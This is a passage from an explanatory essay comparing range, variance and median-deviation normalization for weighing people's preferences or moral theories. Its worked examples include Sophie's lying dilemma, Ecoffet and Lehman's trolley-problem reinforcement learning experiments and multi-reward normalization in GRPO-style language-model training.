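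In the first version of the example, each person's preferences vary most over the decisions that arise at the base they don't want. At the northern base, Nora's standard deviation is 1 and Omar's is 3, so Omar's weight is 1/3 and the system chooses the northern base. At the southern base, the figures are reversed, so the system chooses the southern base. Whichever base a developer expects the crew to work at, the weights based on that forecast will send the crew there, so the two forecasts are equally accurate.

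In the second version, each person's preferences vary most over the decisions at the base that person wants. If the developer expects the crew to work in the north, Nora's standard deviation is 3 and Omar's is 1. Omar's weight is then three times Nora's, so the system chooses the south. If the developer expects the crew to work in the south, the system chooses the north, so neither forecast can come true. The only consistent policy is to use each base half the time, which gives Nora and Omar equal weight and leaves the system indifferent between the bases.

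Updating the scale as new records arrive doesn't remove this circularity. In the second version, the system could keep moving the crew back and forth, and a learning agent that averages over the states it visits faces the same kind of loop. Updating also brings back the foreseeable regret that a fixed prior was supposed to prevent.

It also gives people an incentive to manipulate the records. Suppose Nora and Omar each have an average variance of 4. Nora then doubles the number of requests by submitting new ones to which she is indifferent but over which Omar's variance is 4. Her average variance falls to 2 while his stays at 4, so her weight relative to his rises by 41%. Adding requests that neither of them cares about would not change their relative weights, because it would lower both variances in the same proportion.

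The developer can avoid this circularity by taking the distribution from some other policy and keeping it fixed. A policy that acts at random would work, but it would meet many situations that no sensible system would get into. Records from the service the system replaces are more realistic, and they exist before anyone has a reason to manipulate them. But they also let the old service's choices keep influencing the new system. In the first version of the repair-crew example, if the old crew worked from the northern base, the new system will keep it there.

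## Does variance withstand one extreme option better than range?

Under range normalization, adding S to the list cuts Ben's weight from 1.00 to 0.10, however improbable S is. Under variance normalization, the size of the cut depends on S's probability. This suggests that variance handles extreme options better, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses similar examples to argue against range.

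As Ben's case shows, an extreme option reduces a person's influence over choices among the other options. A method withstands an extreme option if the person keeps most of that influence.

### Four shapes of preference

The paper compares moral theories of four shapes, which people's preferences can have too:

- Two-cluster preferences ("Bipolar" in the paper) divide the options into a good group and a bad group, with tiny differences inside each.
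- Outlier preferences treat most options as roughly equal, but a few as extremely good and a few as extremely bad.
- Top-heavy preferences put most options near the top and a few far below.
- Bottom-heavy preferences put most options near the bottom and a few far above.

Suppose there are 100 equally probable options, and each person's best and worst options are one unit apart. The table shows how much a unit of each person's utility counts relative to a unit for someone with two-cluster preferences.

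| Preferences | Range | Variance | Pairwise difference | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cluster: 50 options at 0, 50 at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outlier: one at 0, 98 at 0.5, one at 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 25 | 50 |
| Top-heavy: one at 0, 99 at 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 25 | 50 |
| Bottom-heavy: 99 at 0, one at 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 25 | 50 |

Range normalization treats all four alike. But if we draw two options at random, they differ by a full unit half the time for the person with two-cluster preferences, while the person with outlier preferences is indifferent between them 96% of the time. Equal weight per unit therefore gives the first person far more influence over ordinary decisions. The other three methods compensate for this to very different degrees.

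Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that variance, median-deviation and pairwise-difference normalization all do better than range here. They don't think we can rank the three by intuition, and they call the argument from cases suggestive, since other cases might favour other methods.

### Sophie and the ban on lying

In their most striking case, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism. On the utilitarian theory, nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

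Under range normalization, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from the best possible world to the worst is on the utilitarian one. Let a happy life count as 1 and a life of agony as −1, and suppose that saving Sophie's family is worth 4. The utilitarian range is then 20 billion, and the gain from lying is only one five-billionth of that range. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only a millionth of one percent. The paper calls this result "incredible" and rejects range normalization because of it.

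The paper doesn't calculate what Sophie should do under variance. If half of all options break the absolute rule, the gap between a forbidden and a permitted option is two standard deviations. Let σ be the standard deviation of the utilitarian values, measured in lives. She should lie only if

0.99 × 4/σ > 0.01 × 2,

which means that σ has to be below 198 lives.

Worlds with ten billion happy or agonized lives make that hard to achieve. If their combined probability is *e*, they add about 10²⁰·*e* to the variance, so *e* has to be below about 4 in 10 quadrillion. If *e* is one in a billion, σ is more than 300,000 lives, and Sophie still shouldn't lie. Variance does much better than range even in this case, because the ban prevails only if her credence in it is above about six in a million, compared with one in five billion under range. But her credence is 1%, so the improvement doesn't change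 what she should do.

Median-deviation normalization does help her. The same extreme worlds add only 10¹⁰·*e* to the average distance from the median, or 10 lives if *e* is one in a billion. The limit is again about 198 lives, so she should lie if the ordinary differences between options are modest.

### Why the probability matters so much

An extreme option with a small probability *e*, at a distance *M* from the average of a person's other options, adds about *e·M*² to her variance. When this term is much larger than the rest of the variance, her standard deviation is about *M*·√*e*. The option adds about *e·M* to her average distance from the median. It adds nearly all of *M* to her range, whatever *e* is.

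For Ben, *M* is 57. If S has a probability of 1%, *M*·√*e* is 5.7, more than twice his standard deviation without S. But *e·M* is only 0.57, compared with an average distance from the median of 2. Here are his weights when P, Q and R share the remaining probability equally:

| Probability of S | Range | Variance | Pairwise difference | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
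| 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

R wins when Ben's weight is between 2/3 and 4/3. If S has a probability of 1%, P still wins under variance normalization, while R wins under pairwise-difference and median-deviation normalization. R wins when the probability of S is below about 1.9% under median deviation, about 1.3% under pairwise difference, and about 0.25% under variance.

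Variance can also do worse than range. If S has a probability of 50%, Ben's weight under variance is 0.085, because his utilities then form two widely separated clusters.

When the options are equally probable, we can say exactly how far variance and range can differ. Suppose a person has *n* options and her range is *r*. Her mean can't be close to both her best and her worst option, and the squared distances of those two from the mean add up to at least *r*²/2. Her variance is therefore at least *r*²/(2*n*). No option is further than *r*/2 from the middle of her range, so her variance is at most *r*²/4. Her standard deviation σ therefore satisfies

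*r*/√(2*n*) ≤ σ ≤ *r*/2.

Switching between the two methods can thus change one person's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most √(*n*/2). With four options, this limit is 1.41, so Ben's weight under variance had to be close to 0.10. With 100 options, the limit is 7.1, which the outlier preferences in the first table reach. Variance normalization therefore protects against extreme options only if the list is long or the distribution gives those options little probability.

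*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) uses a three-option example to show that range normalization violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Two agents have costs of 2 and 4 under option *x*, 4 and 2 under option *y*, and 3 each under option *z*. Range normalization makes *x* and *y* tie. If the costs of *z* change to 1 for the first agent and 8 for the second, the agents' ranges become 3 and 6, and *x* wins. Variance normalization also makes *x* and *y* tie at first and *x* win after the change, because the second agent's standard deviation also becomes exactly twice the first's.

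### When the scale averages over many decisions

So far, all the options have been on a single list. If the planner sets one scale for many decisions, range can withstand an extreme option better than variance can.

When S is added to P, Q and R in 4% of decisions, averaging variances gives Ben a weight of 0.45, so P wins. But his average range is 0.96 × 6 + 0.04 × 60 = 8.16, while Ana's is 6, so normalizing by average range gives him a weight of 0.74, and R wins.

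This happens because averaging ranges makes the effect of S proportional to how often it arises, while averaging variances makes the effect proportional to the square root of that frequency, which is much larger for rare options.

The same is true for Sophie. Suppose every decision offers her one permitted and one forbidden option. One decision in a billion is a choice between the best and worst possible worlds, and in the rest the utilitarian stakes average four lives. The average utilitarian range is then about 24 lives. Saving her family is worth 0.99 × 4/24 = 0.165 and the ban on lying counts for only 0.01, so she should lie. If she averages variances instead, the standard deviation is again more than 300,000 lives, and she should not lie.

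The paper's objection to range therefore works only if Sophie pools every possible option into one list. If she averages instead, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend, range does better than variance in their example.

A defender of variance could average standard deviations instead of variances. Ben's weight would then be 0.75 when S arises in 4% of decisions, and R would win. But the best reason for using variance is the voting argument, which sums squared gaps across decisions and so supports averaging variances. It would give less support to a method that averages standard deviations.

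### Measures that ignore extremes

Some measures of spread resist extreme values much better than any of these. In *How to standardize (if you must)*, D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017) study how to compare figures from different contexts, such as publication counts in mathematics and physics. They prove that any standardization meeting a few conditions uses at most two summary statistics and can be written with one measure of location and one of spread. The z-score and the 0-to-1 scale meet the conditions. So do two "robust z-scores", which use the median for location and either the interquartile range or the median absolute deviation for spread. The conditions don't determine which of these measures to use.

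The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the distribution. As long as S has a probability below 25%, it has no effect on this range, which is 6 for both Ana and Ben. Ben's weight is therefore 1.00, and R wins.

The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median, whereas median-deviation normalization uses the mean distance. The median absolute deviation also ignores S below 25%. It is 2 for Ana and 3 for Ben, so Ben's weight is exactly 2/3, and P and R tie. The result depends on only one gap in each person's utilities.

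These measures fail for people who care about only a few options. If 99 of 100 options are equally good for someone, both measures are zero, and the planner can't divide by them. Yet that person isn't indifferent, and equal say should give her some influence over the one option she cares about.

Protecting someone's ordinary preferences from her extreme ones also has a drawback. Suppose Pia rates one of 1,000 equally probable plans at 1 and the rest at 0. Her opponents each rate half the plans at 1 and the other half, including Pia's favorite, at 0. On that plan, Pia counts as much as one opponent under range normalization, 16 under variance normalization, and 500 under median-deviation normalization.

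A planner therefore can't choose a measure only by how well it resists extremes. Median deviation works well if nobody else would ever choose S, because Ben's dread of S shouldn't reduce his say over P and R. But if the extreme option might actually be chosen, the same resistance to extremes lets one person overrule hundreds.

### An early test in machine learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tried variance normalization on simulated agents that are uncertain between moral theories. They first had to decide which variance to equalize, because philosophers had mostly discussed choices between whole options, while a learning agent takes many small actions in sequence.

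They let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total value that theory *i* expects if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its compromise policy. If there are *k* actions in each state, theory *i*'s average value in state *s* is μ*ᵢ*(*s*) = (1/*k*) Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*). The variance they use is

σ*ᵢ*² = E[(1/*k*) Σ (*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − μ*ᵢ*(*s*))²],

where the sum runs over the actions and the expectation runs over the states that the agent visits. The agent then picks the action with the highest total

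Σ *Cᵢ* · (*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − μ*ᵢ*(*s*)) / √(σ*ᵢ*² + ε),

where *Cᵢ* is the credence in theory *i*, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the terms used so far, this is across-situation normalization. It gives every action in a state the same probability and weights each state by how often the agent visits it.

They derive this formula from a voting budget. Each theory gets the same budget, and its votes in a state use up an amount equal to the sum of their squares. The votes must be a rescaled version of the theory's true values. Subtracting the mean minimizes the sum of squares without changing the votes' effect. If each theory then uses its whole budget over a fixed sequence of states, the sum of squared votes is the same for every theory, which equalizes the average variances. The square thus comes from the budget rule, much as it comes from Euclidean distance in the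 distance argument.

Each theory's values also have to account for how the agent will actually act later. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard training method, estimates them as if that theory alone would choose the next action. Ecoffet and Lehman show the problem in a scenario where the agent can push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save several people, but only after lying to his guard. With Q-learning, the agent often lies and then doesn't push, which is not the best course under either theory. When they instead trained each theory's values on the actions the compromise policy takes, the pointless lie nearly disappeared.

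Training stabilizes if the variances do. They stabilized in the experiments, apart from mild oscillation in the guard scenario, but this isn't guaranteed, for the same reason that the repair crew could keep moving between its two bases. In Ecoffet and Lehman's counterexample, two equally credible theories disagree about a first move, each by 100 units. If the agent makes the second theory's favourite move, it reaches a state where the variance is 4 for the first theory and 100 for the second. Averaging these with the variance of 2,500 in the first state gives 1,252 and 1,300. The first theory's lower variance gives it slightly more weight, so the agent switches to that theory's favourite move. This leads to a state where the variances are 100 and 4, which gives the second theory more weight, and the agent switches back.

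Choosing each move half the time would be stable, and they outline a training method they expect would find this policy. Range normalization wouldn't avoid the cycle, because the average ranges after the first of these moves are 52 and 60.

### Trolley problems and a doomsday button

The main experiments use small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory assigns −1 to each person harmed. The deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm the agent causes, so it assigns −1 to diverting the trolley and 0 to doing nothing. *X* varied between 1 and 10 during training.

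Under variance normalization, the agent used the switch at lower utilitarian credences when the stakes were higher (larger *X*). This happens only because the scale averages over episodes with different values of *X*. If each episode were a single choice, the agent would need a utilitarian credence of 0.84 to use the switch when *X* is 2 and 0.37 when *X* is 10. If the scale were reset for each choice, it would need 0.50 in both cases.

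Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose this action, but in many situations where it had previously used the switch, it now did nothing, because the new action increased the utilitarian variance much more than the deontological variance.

We can reproduce the effect in a single choice with *X* fixed at 10. The table shows the credence in utilitarianism needed to use the switch when the two ordinary actions split the remaining probability equally.

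| Probability of doomsday | Range | Variance | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

With three equally probable actions, variance gives no protection and does slightly worse than range (0.774 against 0.769 before rounding). Median deviation gives the same result as range here, because the three distances from the median always add up to the range. The methods differ much only when doomsday has a low probability, and that probability must be much lower for variance to give protection than for median deviation.

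The doomsday action also affects decisions in which it isn't available. If it appears in 1% of choices and the agent averages the variances, the credence needed in the other 99% rises from 0.50 to 0.71. If the agent averages the ranges instead, it rises only to 0.55.

*PEJWAK* (2026), which presents a method for ranking alternatives on several criteria, reports a similar disturbance when the scale's end points come from the current list of alternatives. Adding an alternative that was worse than every other on all five criteria reversed the order of three pairs. Fixing the end points in advance prevents such reversals.

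The agent could leave doomsday out of the calculation, as the planner did with S, because every theory ranks it below some alternative. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fails if the agent gives even a little credence to a third theory that favours doomsday. Doomsday must then be included again, and it distorts the variances even though it still has no chance of being chosen. They also suggest counting only the actions that the policy takes, but this brings back the earlier problem of zero variance.

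### The alternative they tested

Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance normalization with a method they call Nash voting. Each theory again has a budget, but it can vote freely for or against any action, and it learns to vote in the way that best promotes its own values. The doomsday action did not affect the results of Nash voting, because no theory stood to gain by voting on it.

Letting theories vote strategically caused other problems. In the basic trolley problem, each theory put all its votes on its favourite action, so the more credible theory won however many people were on the track. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first, theories saved some votes and the results depended somewhat on the stakes.

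Nash voting also missed compromises. In another scenario, the agent could push a large man, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit *X* people. These options are worth −1, −2 and −*X* on the utilitarian theory and −4, −1 and 0 on the deontological one. Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artifacts. It sometimes chose it after training in which each theory's opponent was uncertain.

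Variance normalization readily chooses the compromise, but no more readily than range normalization does. In a single choice with *X* at 10, variance picks the compromise when the utilitarian credence is between 0.23 and 0.88, and range picks it when the credence is between 0.22 and 0.87.

The experiments were small, with one training run for each variant. Where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. They didn't train an agent with range normalization, so their results don't show whether variance normalization is better. The doomsday result is still convincing, because the arithmetic predicts it.

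### Later work

Research on moral uncertainty in machines has since explored ways to combine theories without rescaling them. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a deontological theory. The utilitarian values of its two options are −1 and −2, but the deontological values are −10,000 and −1,000, so the deontological theory determines the choice if the robot adds the two theories' values. The paper proposes discarding the most extreme evaluations of each option before averaging, or ranking options by their median evaluation across theories.

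With either method, an extreme view about one option doesn't change the scores of the others, so Ben's dread of S would affect only S's score. But both methods assume that the theories already share a scale, which is what normalization is meant to provide.

Two more recent works change how much each theory counts. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) replaces credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) adjusts the credence in a theory for each action, for example by lowering it where the robot can't predict the consequences well.

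The closest recent parallels to variance normalization come from training language models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm converts their rewards into z-scores within that group. *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) extend this to several rewards, such as correctness and format, by normalizing each reward separately before adding them up. Each reward corresponds to a person, and the sampled responses are the reference distribution.

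Because the groups are small, a single extreme reward can greatly distort the z-scores. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that as one reward in a group of *G* responses grows, its z-score never exceeds √(*G* − 1), while the differences between the other z-scores shrink towards zero.

For example, suppose four of eight responses are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other four get 0. The gap between correct and wrong responses is two standard deviations. If a faulty grader gives one correct response a reward of 101, that response's z-score is only 2.65, but the gap between the other correct responses and the wrong ones falls to 0.03 standard deviations. Correctness then has about 1/66 of its previous weight relative to any other reward in the sum. Range normalization would have cut it to about 1/100, so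 variance normalization is only slightly better.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and the median absolute deviation. In the example, the gap stays at two units despite the grading error. But if only two of the eight responses are correct, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the result depends on the small constant in the formula that prevents division by zero.

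Because these methods reset the scale for every prompt, an extreme score on one prompt doesn't reduce a reward's influence on the others. But they also give little total influence to a reward that rarely differs between responses. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a normalized reward has a variance of about one in each group, or is zero throughout if all the responses score the same. A reward that rarely differs is therefore zero in most groups, and *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that its total influence is proportional to how often it differs. Averaging variances over all prompts would give such a reward more influence on the prompts where it differs, but would also let one extreme score affect every prompt.

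Sometimes a large spread is deliberate. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a system to plan vehicle movements, warns that dividing by the standard deviation can distort training when reward sizes express priorities. A designer who makes the crash penalty very large wants crashes to dominate the total, and a scale that shrinks the penalty defeats that purpose.
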